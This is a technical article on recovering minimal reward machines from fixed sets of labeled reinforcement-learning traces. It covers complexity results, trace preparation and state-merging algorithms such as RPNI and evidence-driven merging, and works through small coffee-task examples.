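# Identifying minimal reward machines from a fixed set of labeled traces

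## Reward machines and the problem of recovering them from traces

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. The standard theory assumes that the reward at each step depends only on the present state of the environment and the action taken there. Many ordinary tasks break this assumption because whether an action should be rewarded also depends on what happened earlier. A reward machine is a small finite automaton that tracks the relevant part of the past and outputs a reward at every step.

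In the original use of reward machines, a designer writes one by hand and an agent learns from it. The reverse problem is to find the smallest machine that accounts for the rewards recorded in a fixed set of event sequences. Automata theorists have studied versions of this problem since the 1970s under the name passive identification, and much of their work applies to reward machines.

### A reward that depends on history

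The customary example, the office gridworld, comes from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*. An agent walks about a floor plan that contains, among other things, a coffee machine and an office. In the coffee task it earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office after picking up coffee, and 0 at every other step. (The full version also has decorations, which the agent must not step on.)

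*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) traces one successful walk on this grid. The agent starts in cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, and goes down twice to the office in cell (4, 4). The last move earns a reward of 1. If the agent had gone straight down from its starting cell, it would have made the same last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but earned nothing. Position and action together do not determine the reward, so the reward is non-Markovian.

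The order of a few high-level events determines the reward. A labelling function maps each of the agent's steps to a label, the set of events true at that step. The walk above becomes { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}, where the first label belongs to the starting cell. A trace pairs such a sequence of labels with the sequence of rewards received, and leaves out the cells and moves.

### The reward machine as a Mealy machine

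Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward machine over a set P of events. Its inputs are the labels, that is, the subsets of P, which together form the set 2^P. The machine has four further parts:

- a finite set V of states,
- an initial state in V,
- a transition function δ: V × 2^P → V,
- an output function σ: V × 2^P → ℝ.

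When the machine is in state v and reads label ℓ, it outputs the reward σ(v, ℓ) and moves to state δ(v, ℓ). This makes it a Mealy machine, an automaton whose output depends on both its current state and its current input. The size of a reward machine is its number of states. Toro Icarte and colleagues also allow a more general version, in which each state outputs a reward function over the environment's states and actions. They call the version that outputs numbers a simple reward machine.

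The states are the machine's memory. If the reward depends only on the current label, one state is enough. Additional states let the machine treat the same label differently depending on which labels came before it. Because this memory is finite, no reward machine can reward an agent according to how many times it has visited a place if that number has no upper limit.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is the special case in which the only outputs are "accept" and "reject" and only the output at the end of a sequence counts. Most of the literature on passive identification concerns DFAs. Its results carry over, except that a Mealy machine can need fewer states than a DFA because it attaches outputs to transitions rather than to states. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf, 2022) gives the example of all binary strings that end in 0, which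 a Mealy machine can recognise with one state, while a DFA needs two.

### Why anyone would want the machine back

The program that computes rewards is usually a black box. The agent, or a person reading its logs, sees the rewards but not the rule that produces them. A recovered reward machine expresses that rule in terms of named events. For example, the task "first coffee, then the office" can take up thousands of steps in a log but only two rows in the machine's transition table.

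Parac and colleagues count this interpretability among the machine's advantages, along with the engineering work that learning a machine saves. Xu and colleagues point out that even a person who knows the reward function may find it hard to write down as an automaton. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) adds a use outside engineering, inferring the intentions of an agent, possibly a human one, to design better incentives. All of this depends on the vocabulary of labels, because a machine over those labels cannot include the event that actually triggers the reward if that event is not among them.

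### The passive task

Xu and colleagues define a sample X as a finite set of traces (λ, ρ), where λ is a sequence of labels and ρ is a sequence of rewards of the same length. A machine H is consistent with X if H(λ) = ρ for every trace in X, meaning that it outputs the recorded reward at every step. Their task is to construct a minimal machine, which is a consistent machine with the fewest states.

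Consistency with the traces is too weak a requirement on its own. A prefix tree, which has a separate node for every distinct beginning of a trace, reproduces any noise-free sample but predicts nothing about sequences outside it. Requiring few states forces the machine to reuse them, which makes it generalise. Xu and colleagues describe this requirement as a form of Occam's razor.

In passive learning, the learner gets only X. In active learning, it can make queries. For example, it may ask for the output for a label sequence it chooses, as in Dana Angluin's classic framework, or for extensions of particular trajectories, as in Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. Other methods gather new traces in a loop. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues has an agent act using the current machine, adds any episode whose rewards contradict that machine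 to the sample, and then infers a new machine. Each inference in that loop is an instance of the passive task. Outside such loops, the passive setting matters most where further interaction is scarce, as Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) argue in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) lists two alternatives to finding the smallest consistent machine: finding the machine whose best policy earns the most reward, and finding the one that best predicts what the agent will observe next. In that paper, reward machines give memory to an agent that cannot see its whole environment, and the smallest machine can be nearly useless for this. The smallest machine is still the natural target for someone who wants to know what earns reward.

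### A sample of four traces

In the coffee task with two events, c stands for the label {coffee} and o for the label {office}, and the traces omit steps at which neither event occurs. The sample X has four traces, each written in compact form as its labels followed by its rewards: (oo, 00), (co, 01), (oco, 001) and (cco, 001). In the first trace, the agent visits the office twice without coffee and earns nothing. In the last, it picks up coffee twice and earns a reward of 1 at the office.

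Here is a candidate machine with two states, v₀ for "no coffee yet" and v₁ for "has coffee". It starts in v₀.

| State | On reading c | On reading o |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | go to v₁, reward 0 | stay in v₀, reward 0 |
| v₁ | stay in v₁, reward 0 | go to v₀, reward 1 |

To check it against X, replay each trace from v₀ and compare the outputs with the record.

| Labels | States visited | Machine's rewards | Recorded rewards |
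|---|---|---|---|
| oo | v₀, v₀, v₀ | 00 | 00 |
| co | v₀, v₁, v₀ | 01 | 01 |
| oco | v₀, v₀, v₁, v₀ | 001 | 001 |
| cco | v₀, v₁, v₁, v₀ | 001 | 001 |

All four agree, so the machine is consistent. It is also minimal, because a machine with one state must give the same reward every time it reads o, and the recorded rewards for o include both 0 and 1.

It is not the only minimal machine, though. Two states, two labels and two possible rewards allow 256 different tables, and the ones that fit can be found by hand. The first o in oo has reward 0, so v₀ must output 0 on o. The o in co has reward 1, so c must lead from v₀ to v₁, and v₁ must output 1 on o. The second o in oo also has reward 0, so o must keep the machine in v₀. The last o in cco has reward 1, so c must keep the machine in v₁ once it is there. The reward for c is always 0, so both states must output 0 on c. With these entries fixed,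 the machine also gives the correct rewards for oco.

The state the machine enters after a delivery is still undetermined. If it returns to v₀, as in the table above, the agent needs fresh coffee before it earns another reward at the office. If it stays in v₁, every later visit to the office is rewarded. On the sequence coo, the first machine outputs 010 and the second outputs 011. No trace in X continues past a reward, so the sample cannot distinguish between them.

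Whether this matters depends on the environment. In the office gridworld, the episode ends at the delivery, so the sequence coo can never occur. More generally, Xu and colleagues note that several machines can encode the same reward function, because they need to agree only on the label sequences that the environment can produce.

### How hard the problem is

Pencil and paper are enough for four short traces, but trying every table soon becomes infeasible. Ten states with the same two labels and two rewards already allow 20²⁰ tables, or about 10²⁶, though many of these differ only in the names of their states. The question is whether a cleverer method can avoid this rapid growth.

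There is almost certainly no algorithm that always finds a minimal reward machine in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input. Even deciding whether any machine with at most k states is consistent with a given sample is NP-complete, a result that goes back to E. Mark Gold's *Complexity of automaton identification from given data* (1978). A proposed machine is quick to check, since replaying the traces takes one table lookup per label. But an algorithm that always solved the decision problem in polynomial time would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This would prove P = NP, which few complexity theorists expect.

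The problem is difficult because some beginnings of traces must lead to different states. In X, the state after o must differ from the state after c, because reading o next gives a different reward in each case. A large sample contains many such conflicts. Finding the fewest states then resembles colouring a graph with the fewest colours, where each vertex is the beginning of a trace and conflicting beginnings need different colours.

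Chenyi Zhang turned the resemblance into a proof for DFAs in 2020. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) retell the argument in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, and it adapts easily to reward machines. Given any graph, the construction uses one label for each vertex and one for each edge. For each edge e between vertices p and q, the sample contains the traces (pe, 01) and (qe, 00). The machine must be in different states after p and after q, since e earns 1 after p and 0 after q. A consistent machine with k states therefore gives a colouring of the graph with at most k colours, in which each vertex's colour is the state its label leads to. Conversely, any colouring with k colours gives a consistent machine with k states. A triangle, for example, gives six traces of two labels each, and the smallest machine consistent with them has three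 states. Deciding how many colours a graph needs is one of the oldest known NP-complete problems, so finding the smallest machine is at least as hard.

Later authors cite Gold's theorem for DFAs, but Lingg and colleagues point out that Gold's automata were Mealy machines. This makes the theorem more directly relevant to reward machines, which are also Mealy machines. Lingg and colleagues also found errors in two published adaptations of the theorem to DFAs over a two-letter alphabet, and supplied a correct proof. Xu and colleagues call the hardness of their task a direct consequence of Gold's result. However, Gold's data contain only the last output for each input string, while a reward trace contains the output at every step, and this extra information could in principle make the problem easier.

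Dumitru and colleagues prove that the identification problem remains NP-complete for Mealy machines even when every output is recorded and there are only two input labels, two output values and a single trace. Their construction joins many short traces into one, separated by long runs of a single label. Each run acts as a reset by forcing any sufficiently small machine back into the same state.

Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, showed that even guaranteeing a machine only somewhat larger than the minimum is hard. Let opt be the number of states in the smallest consistent DFA. Unless P = NP, for any constant k, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent DFA with fewer than optᵏ states. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm that always found one with fewer than opt³ states, which is fewer than a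 thousand when the minimum is ten, would imply P = NP. This result also holds for a two-letter alphabet.

Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014) sharpened the bound in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, showing that for a sample of size n, coming within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum is NP-hard for every ε > 0. The prefix tree, without any merging, already comes within a factor proportional to n, so in the worst case a fast method can guarantee little improvement over it. Dumitru and colleagues extend Pitt and Warmuth's polynomial bound to Mealy machines with an output at every step, if the sample may contain several traces. The question is open for a single trace, where their construction does not even rule out a fast method that always stays within twice the minimum.

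Minimising a given DFA is still fast, because the automaton already determines the label of every possible sequence. A sample gives labels for only some sequences, and the hard part is choosing the rest so that few states suffice. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin showed in 1973 that polynomial time is enough if the sample covers all strings up to a given length. However, Pitt and Warmuth report that Angluin proved the problem is NP-hard again once even a small fixed fraction of those strings is missing. Traces that an agent happened to produce will rarely come close to such coverage.

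### What this means for the choice of method

Two families of methods are in use. State-merging algorithms such as RPNI start from the prefix tree and merge states as long as the result stays consistent. They run in polynomial time and always return a consistent machine, but without special assumptions about the sample, the machine is not guaranteed to be minimal. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, describe the best-known greedy variant as a search for a good local optimum. Exact methods encode the existence of a consistent machine with k states as a logical formula, pass it to a SAT solver, and increase k until the formula is satisfiable. The resulting machine is guaranteed to be minimal, but nobody can usefully bound the running time in advance.

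The hardness theorems rule out having both advantages on every sample, but they do not show that any particular sample is hard. Ulyantsev and colleagues report that modern solvers handle difficult instances efficiently. However, Xu and colleagues found in 2019 that the SAT approach did not scale to large problems, so they used a version of RPNI in their experiments. Their proof that the agent converges to an optimal policy relies on minimal machines and therefore did not apply to these experiments, although the policies usually converged anyway. More recently, Wu and colleagues developed a method based on direct merging that ran up to a thousand times faster than earlier approaches that used integer programming or hidden Markov models.

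The choice between state merging and a solver depends largely on whether one needs to show that no smaller machine fits the traces. A seven-state machine produced by merging fits them, but some of its states may be separate only because of the order in which the algorithm merged states. If that matters, one can take seven as an upper bound and use a solver to check whether a six-state machine also fits.

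## Preparing the traces

State merging and exact search both start from a finite list of label sequences with outputs attached. Reinforcement-learning logs rarely come in that form, so someone has to decide what counts as an output, which steps to keep and which events the labels should include. Each decision can change the resulting machine, even with the same algorithm.

### Rewards or verdicts

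The sample X has a reward for every step, but another common format gives each trace a single label. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law, Jonsson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes goal traces, which end with the task achieved, dead-end traces, which end in failure, and incomplete traces, which stop before the episode is over. Its automaton has an accepting state and a rejecting state, and can leave neither. The automaton must finish a goal trace in the accepting state, a dead-end trace in the rejecting state and an incomplete trace in any other state. Numerical rewards are then set by convention. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022), for example, the reward is 1 on entering an accepting state and 0 at every other step.

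Verdicts do not show when rewards were earned. In X, oo is an incomplete trace, and co, oco and cco are goal traces. An automaton that accepts as soon as it reads c gives the right verdict on all four, because it stays in the accepting state when o follows. But it describes the wrong task, in which fetching coffee is enough. The rewards in X rule this automaton out, since c earns 0. To rule it out with verdicts, one has to add c to the sample as a separate incomplete trace.

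A verdict can distinguish failure from an ordinary step even when both give the same reward. In the full office task, stepping on a decoration ends the episode with a reward of 0, which is also the reward for walking down a corridor.

A plain DFA can only accept or reject a trace. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, point out that complex rewards therefore require several DFAs, and that earlier rewards can then no longer serve as memory for explaining later ones. Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016), in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, numbered the possible outputs in binary and learned one DFA for each digit, so that four outputs need two DFAs. In their experiments, an algorithm that learned a single machine with all the outputs did better.

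A different translation into a DFA keeps all the rewards. Xu and colleagues treat each pair of a label and a reward as one symbol. Their DFA accepts a sequence of pairs exactly when the reward machine would output those rewards for those labels. It has the n states of the reward machine, all accepting, plus one rejecting sink. In state v, on reading the pair (ℓ, r), it moves to δ(v, ℓ) if σ(v, ℓ) = r, and to the sink otherwise. It never leaves the sink. A machine with n states therefore becomes a DFA with n + 1 states. For the two-state coffee machine, the result is:

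| State | (c, 0) | (c, 1) | (o, 0) | (o, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | v₁ | sink | v₀ | sink |
| v₁ | v₁ | sink | sink | v₀ |
| sink | sink | sink | sink | sink |

Xu and colleagues need this translation only for a proof. Anyone who wants to use it with DFA software has to add negative examples, because the DFA should accept every recorded trace, and a one-state DFA that accepts everything already does. The negative examples can be derived from the traces because a reward machine is deterministic, so the same sequence of labels always earns the same rewards. Since c earned 0 in the trace co, the DFA must reject (c, 1). Since the o after it earned 1, the DFA must also reject (c, 0)(o, 0).

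The Python library AALpy makes this detour unnecessary because it infers Mealy machines directly from sequences of input-output pairs (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025, *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*).

Each trace also needs one reward per label. The successful office walk has five labels but only four rewards, because its first label describes the starting cell. One can delete that label or give it a reward of 0. Deleting it is risky if a relevant event can be true at the start, for instance if the agent sometimes begins at the coffee machine.

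### Building the prefix tree

Most methods next combine the traces into a prefix tree, as follows:

1. Create a root node for the empty prefix.
2. For each trace, start at the root and read the labels in order.
3. If the current node already has an edge for the next label, follow it. Otherwise, add an edge with that label and its recorded reward, leading to a new node.

For X, this gives nine nodes. The number after each node is the reward on the edge leading to it.

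- empty prefix
  - o, 0
    - oo, 0
    - oc, 0
      - oco, 1
  - c, 0
    - co, 1
    - cc, 0
      - cco, 1

The four traces contain ten labels but produce only eight edges, because oo and oco share their first o, and co and cco share their first c. Sharing nodes is safe because a deterministic machine always reaches the same state after the same labels. It also means an exact solver has to assign states to only nine nodes, instead of to the fourteen positions in the separate traces.

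Xu and colleagues describe the tree as a partial reward machine, since its output is undefined for any sequence that leaves the tree. The nodes co, oco and cco have no outgoing edges, so X cannot determine what happens after a delivery. If the data consist of verdicts, only the nodes where a trace ends have one. Five of the nine nodes for X then have no verdict, including c, and the coffee-only automaton fits the data because c has none.

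Toro Icarte and colleagues also count how many traces pass through each node. These counts show how much evidence supports each part of the tree, although a strict consistency check does not use them.

### Removing repeated labels

An agent often spends many steps in a row under the same label, for instance while it crosses a room. Compression keeps one label from each such stretch. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested this in experiments from 2020. On a task that required both coffee and mail, compression cut the average learning time from 9,315 seconds to 19, and the average length of the example traces from 78 labels to 4. On a task with four locations to visit in order, learning took 163 seconds with compression, while every run without it timed out.

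Compression assumes that repeating a label makes no difference. Logicians call a property stutter-invariant if repeating elements of a sequence never changes whether the property holds. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) cites Peled and Wilke's result that a property in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, is stutter-invariant exactly when it can be expressed without the operator "next". For example, "the office at some point after coffee" is stutter-invariant, but "at the charger for two steps in a row" is not.

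A machine inferred from compressed traces will later read uncompressed ones, so it has to handle repeated labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore require that a label that leads into a state not lead out of it. Formally, if δ(u, ℓ) = v, then δ(v, ℓ) = v.

This constraint excludes some tasks. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 on its second consecutive step at a charger, labeled h, and nothing for staying longer. The sequence hhh then earns 010. Compression reduces it to a single h with reward 0, so the reward of 1 is lost from the sample. In the correct machine, h leads from the first state to a second, and from there to a third, which the constraint forbids. Xu and colleagues give the more realistic example of a vehicle that must stop for exactly one time unit at certain intersections. After compression, a legal stop looks the same as one that is too long.

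Even on a suitable task, the constraint may not be enough to reproduce the rewards exactly, because compression deletes rewards along with labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues could ignore this because their search fits the transitions to the labels and estimates the rewards afterwards. Compressing X, for example, leaves only (o, 0), (co, 01) and (oco, 001). The constraint now permits a two-state machine in which the first o leads to v₁ and every further o gives a reward of 1. This machine outputs 01 on oo, although the rewards in the original trace were 00.

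One remedy is to check that every deleted step earned 0, as it did in X, and to require the machine to output 0 whenever a label repeats. This excludes the faulty machine, but also the one that stays in v₁ after a delivery, leaving only the one that returns to v₀. The sequence coo now has a definite output, 010, entirely because of the added rule.

### Removing events that change nothing

In many logs the most frequent label is the empty one, { }. Wu and colleagues remove labels like this before inference, which made their method about fifteen times faster on a large dataset. They start from a list of labels that, according to prior knowledge, never change the machine's state. They delete these labels and their outputs from the traces, infer a machine from the rest, and then add each deleted label back to every state as a self-loop, a transition from the state to itself.

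The traces in X already omit the steps at which nothing happens, which is the first half of this procedure. Restoring { } to the coffee machine adds one column to its table, with the entry "stay, reward 0" in both rows.

In the machines that Wu and colleagues infer, the labels that can change the state produce no rewards. In an ordinary reward machine, any label can do both. A deleted label must therefore leave the state unchanged and earn the same reward in every state, or the self-loops will not reproduce the recorded rewards. The label c in X always earns 0, but it cannot be deleted because it changes the state.

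The order of the two clean-up steps matters. Two separate visits to the coffee machine might appear in the log as c, { }, c. Compressing first preserves both visits, but deleting the empty label first gives c, c, which compression then shortens to c, as if the agent had gone only once.

Wrongly listing a label as harmless can also corrupt the data. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues include a variant of the coffee task in which the agent drops its coffee when it steps on a decoration. The sequence coffee, decoration, office therefore earns 000. Deleting decorations as irrelevant turns this trace into (co, 00), which contradicts the trace (co, 01) in X.

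### The consistency test

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) calls two traces prefix-inconsistent if, for some i, their first i labels agree but their first i rewards differ. No reward machine can reproduce both traces, however many states it has, because a deterministic machine gives the same rewards for the same sequence of labels.

The test needs almost no extra work, because building the prefix tree exposes any clash as an edge that would need two different rewards. If there is no clash, the tree itself reproduces every trace, so a consistent machine exists.

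Hyde and Santos call it a reward conflict when the same action leads between the same two environment states but earns different rewards. The agent's last step into the office is an example. Adding machine states can resolve a reward conflict if the labels before it differ, but it cannot resolve a clash, where the labels are identical.

A clash can have several causes:

- A relevant event is missing from the labels, as when someone deletes the decorations from the coffee-dropping task.
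- A label is wrong. If a sensor misses the coffee in (oco, 001), the trace becomes (oo, 01) once the empty step is gone, which contradicts (oo, 00).
- The reward is random. In a mining task that Corazza and colleagues use, the price of ore varies, so the same labels can earn 0.95 on one run and 1 on another.
- Part of the environment's state is hidden. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a domain in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms. If the labels covered only the button and the rooms, the same sequence could earn 1 on one run and 0 on the next.

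The raw logs help narrow down the possible causes. If the two runs differ in some observation or action before their rewards diverge, a new or corrected event may separate them. If every observation and action is the same, no event defined on that record can separate them. The cause is then either chance or something the agent could not observe, and specialised methods for noisy data can be used.

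Noisy traces can still pass the test. Corazza and colleagues warn that noisy traces without clashes can lead to an impractically large machine that reproduces the noise. A clash can appear only where two traces share a beginning. In X, only two of the eight edges carry more than one trace, so the test compares very few rewards. Long and varied traces may share even less.

### Choosing the events

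The labels limit which tasks any method can recover. Parac and colleagues state that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the episode. Even with such labels, a reward machine can distinguish histories only by a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition, as Toro Icarte and colleagues showed in 2020.

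A missing event does not always cause a clash. Suppose the labels cover mail but not coffee, and every agent in the log that fetched coffee also fetched mail. The sample would pass the test, and the smallest machine might reward delivering mail.

To avoid leaving anything out, the label can be the agent's whole transition, meaning its state, action and next state. Corazza and colleagues suggest this for users who cannot provide a labelling function. With such labels, however, exact sequences seldom recur, so traces share few nodes in the tree and the test has little to compare. Hyde and Santos instead infer the relevant events along with the machine. Shehab and colleagues also work without given labels, since writing a labelling function by hand can be difficult.

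Including too many events is also a problem. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues restricted the vocabulary to events relevant to the task, the learning time for the coffee and mail task fell from 18.9 seconds to 1.5, and the number of example traces from 29 to 16. They explain that the learner no longer needed examples to rule out irrelevant events. Their agent could collect such examples, but a learner with a fixed sample cannot, so an event that happened to coincide with the reward may end up in the machine.

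## Merging states: RPNI, evidence-driven merging and k-tails

State-merging algorithms shrink the prefix tree by merging nodes that could be the same state of the underlying machine. Each merge creates a loop or a shared path, so the merged machine also assigns rewards to label sequences outside the sample. The algorithms differ in how they decide whether two nodes match and in the order in which they try pairs.

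### Merging and folding

To merge a node b into a node r, an algorithm redirects b's incoming edge to r, then makes b's outgoing edges start at r. If r already has an outgoing edge with the same label as one of b's, a deterministic machine can keep only one of the two. If their rewards differ, the merge fails and the algorithm undoes it. Otherwise, the algorithm must also merge the nodes that the two edges lead to, which may force further merges. This process is known as folding, and von Berg and Aichernig call its individual steps implied merges.

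A single merge can reach far into the tree. In the nine-node tree for X, merging node o into the root goes as follows:

1. The root's edge for o now leads back to the root, with reward 0.
2. Node o has its own edge for o, also with reward 0, which leads to oo. The rewards agree, so oo merges into the root.
3. Node o has an edge for c with reward 0, which leads to oc. The root's edge for c also has reward 0 and leads to node c, so oc merges into c.
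4. Both oc and c have an edge for o with reward 1, so oco merges into co.

Three pairs of rewards agreed and none disagreed, so the algorithm keeps the merge. The merge removes four of the nine nodes. It also generalises, because the loop at the root gives a reward of 0 for any number of office visits before the first coffee, although no trace in X has more than two.

For a reward machine, this comparison of rewards is the only compatibility test. If just one of the two nodes has an edge for some label, there is nothing to compare, and the merged node keeps that edge.

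### Red and blue nodes

The tree for X has 36 pairs of nodes, but a tree with ten thousand nodes has about fifty million. Most state-merging algorithms therefore use the red-blue framework, which Baumgartner and Verwer (2026), in *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, trace to Lang, Pearlmutter and Price in 1998. Red nodes are the states that the algorithm has settled on. Blue nodes are those that a single edge connects to a red node, and all the others are white. At the start, only the root is red. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

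1. If some blue node cannot merge with any red node, promote it to red.
2. Otherwise, merge a blue node into a red node and fold.
3. Work out the blue nodes again, and stop when there are none.

Only red-blue pairs are candidates for merging, which saves time and keeps folding simple. Baumgartner and Verwer point out that every non-red node has exactly one parent, so the part of the machine below a blue node is still a tree. Folding works down this tree and stops at its leaves.

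The framework does not specify which merge to make when several are possible, or which node to promote when several cannot be merged. Von Berg and Aichernig promote the earliest node in a fixed order, while Baumgartner and Verwer promote the one that the most traces pass through. The choice of merge matters more and is the main difference between RPNI and evidence-driven merging.

### RPNI on the four traces

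José Oncina and Pedro García published RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference) in 1992. They designed it for DFAs, and others later extended it to Mealy machines (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025, *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars*). RPNI accepts the first merge that works. It usually considers nodes in order of their label sequences, from shortest to longest, with sequences of the same length in alphabetical order (Guha, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms*). With c before o, the order of the nodes for X is root, c, o, cc, co, oc, oo, cco, oco.

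| Blue node | Tried with | Outcome | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | root | fails, since o earns 1 after c but 0 at the root; c becomes red | 9 |
| o | root | succeeds, and folding removes oo, oc and oco | 5 |
| cc | root | fails, since o earns 1 after cc but 0 at the root | 5 |
| cc | c | succeeds, and folding merges cco into co | 3 |
| co | root | succeeds, with no rewards to compare | 2 |

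After five attempts, the two remaining states are the root ("no coffee yet") and c ("has coffee"). They form the minimal machine in which the agent needs fresh coffee after each delivery.

Nothing in the data supports the last merge. By that point, co stands for all three deliveries, and no trace continues past a delivery, so no reward could contradict the merge. Merging co into c would also have succeeded and produced the other minimal machine, which rewards every later visit to the office. RPNI merged co into the root because the root comes first in its order. The finished table does not show that the data left this choice open. In the entry for o in the coffee state, the reward of 1 comes from the traces, but the next state does not.

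### RPNI for reward machines

Xu and colleagues call their version of the algorithm RPNI-RM. The original RPNI builds its tree from the accepted sequences alone and checks each merge against the rejected ones. RPNI-RM builds its tree from all the traces and checks merges against the recorded rewards, so it needs no rejected sequences. If some states still lack a transition for some label when no more merges are possible, RPNI-RM adds the missing transitions and sends them all to an extra sink state with a fixed, arbitrary output. For X no transitions are missing, since both states have an edge for both labels.

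RPNI-RM always returns a machine consistent with the sample, because it starts from a consistent tree and keeps only merges that preserve consistency. Its running time is polynomial in the number of symbols in the sample, because that number limits the size of the tree and each operation on the tree takes polynomial time. If the sample is rich enough, RPNI returns the true machine.

On other samples the result may not be minimal, so the convergence proof of Xu and colleagues does not cover RPNI-RM. The proof assumes exact inference, which always returns a minimal machine. Since the true machine is consistent with every sample, a minimal machine never has more states than the true one. There are finitely many machines within that size, and each new trace that contradicts the current machine rules it out permanently, so the learning loop must eventually stop changing the machine. RPNI-RM can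 return a machine larger than the true one, so this limit on the number of candidates does not apply.

In their three case studies from 2019, Xu and colleagues ran RPNI using the software library libalf and compared their loop with two baselines. One was Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with an added memory of which labels had already occurred. The other was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level controller chooses subtasks and neural networks carry them out. The results come from ten runs per scenario, and those for the last two scenarios are averaged over four tasks each.

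| Scenario | Steps until the RPNI loop reached an optimal policy | Result of both baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Driving under right-of-way rules | under 100,000 | almost no reward after up to 2,000,000 steps |
| Office gridworld | under 150,000 | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-style crafting | under 400,000 | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

(For the crafting tasks, the introduction to the paper gives the baselines 60% instead of 50%.)

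The margins are large, but the Q-learning baseline was weak. Its memory records whether a label has occurred, not when or how often. That is enough for a single coffee delivery, but the driving task requires the vehicle to stop for exactly one time unit at each of a series of intersections. Every label has soon occurred at least once, and the memory then stops changing. The case studies also do not test RPNI on a fixed sample, since the loop added new traces whenever it found the current machine was wrong.

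In one driving run, the final machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every label sequence the environment could produce. A reader of that machine would have seen different rules from the ones the designers wrote, even though the agent's policy was optimal.

*Hybrid Offline Passive Grammatical Inference and Online Planning for Non-Markovian Tasks*, a later paper by Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, keeps RPNI but separates inference from reinforcement learning. Its method, HiPO, first runs RPNI on a fixed set of successful and failed trajectories to obtain a DFA. The agent starts interacting with the environment only after that, using Q-learning on pairs of environment and DFA states. The paper tests HiPO on collecting coffee and mail and going to the office in order, and on a four-step crafting task on a 15 × 15 grid. HiPO earned more reward per unit of time than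 the loop of Xu and colleagues and two query-based methods.

HiPO had an advantage in this comparison because it began with trajectories that already completed the task, while its competitors had to find their own. HiPO also outperformed the Q-learning baseline with a memory of past labels. That comparison was fairer because Alinejad and colleagues counted the steps in the fixed dataset towards HiPO's total. They describe the DFA from RPNI as minimal, but RPNI guarantees only that no further merge is possible.

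Guha and colleagues learned larger automata by no longer requiring them to be minimal. They study one-counter automata, which are finite automata with an added counter. An earlier learning method used a SAT solver to find minimal automata, and they replaced the solver with an algorithm based on RPNI. On a class in which the input symbol alone determines how the counter changes, the solver-based method failed on most automata with more than 20 states. The new method learned most of those with up to 60 states and nearly half of those with 100. Wu and colleagues have adapted RPNI for agents that cannot observe the whole environment.

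### How the order of merges can add states

On X, RPNI finds a minimal machine whether c or o comes first, but a small change to the sample makes this false. Suppose the log lacks co and cco and instead contains an episode that broke off just after the agent picked up coffee. The sample is then (c, 0), (oo, 00) and (oco, 001), and the two-state coffee machine still reproduces all three traces.

With c before o, RPNI starts by merging c into the root. No trace continues past c, so nothing stands in the way, but the root now has a loop for c and treats coffee as irrelevant. The damage appears at the next step. Merging o into the root would fold oc into the root as well, where o earns 0, but o earns 1 after oc. RPNI therefore promotes o. Node oc then fails against both red nodes, because o earns 0 from each of them, and becomes red too. The last two nodes merge into the root, and the result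 has three states:

| State | On reading c | On reading o |
|---|---|---|
| root | stay, reward 0 | go to o, reward 0 |
| o | go to oc, reward 0 | go to root, reward 0 |
| oc | no entry | go to root, reward 1 |

This machine is consistent with the sample but describes a different task, in which coffee counts only after a first visit to the office. On the sequence co it outputs 00, while the real reward is 01.

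With o before c, RPNI merges o into the root first, and folding joins oc to c. Node c now has an edge for o with reward 1, so it cannot merge into the root, and RPNI promotes it. The result has two states and outputs 01 on co. (No trace contains two coffees in a row, so both machines lack one entry for c. RPNI-RM would add a sink state to each, although the missing edge could lead to an existing state just as well.)

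The number of red nodes is therefore not a lower bound on the number of states. Two nodes that clash in the original tree must be different states in every consistent machine. After the first merge, however, a clash may result from that merge. In the example, o and the root are the same state in the coffee machine, and they clash only because c has already been merged into the root.

### Evidence-driven merging

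The merge of c into the root succeeded without any comparisons, while the merge of o passed several. Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) uses this difference. It scores every possible red-blue merge and carries out the highest-scoring one. In von Berg and Aichernig's implementation, the score is the number of nodes the merge removes, including those removed by folding.

In the modified sample, merging c into the root removes only c and scores 1. Merging o into the root removes o, oo and oc, and scores 3. EDSM therefore merges o first and reaches the two-state machine whichever label comes first in the alphabet.

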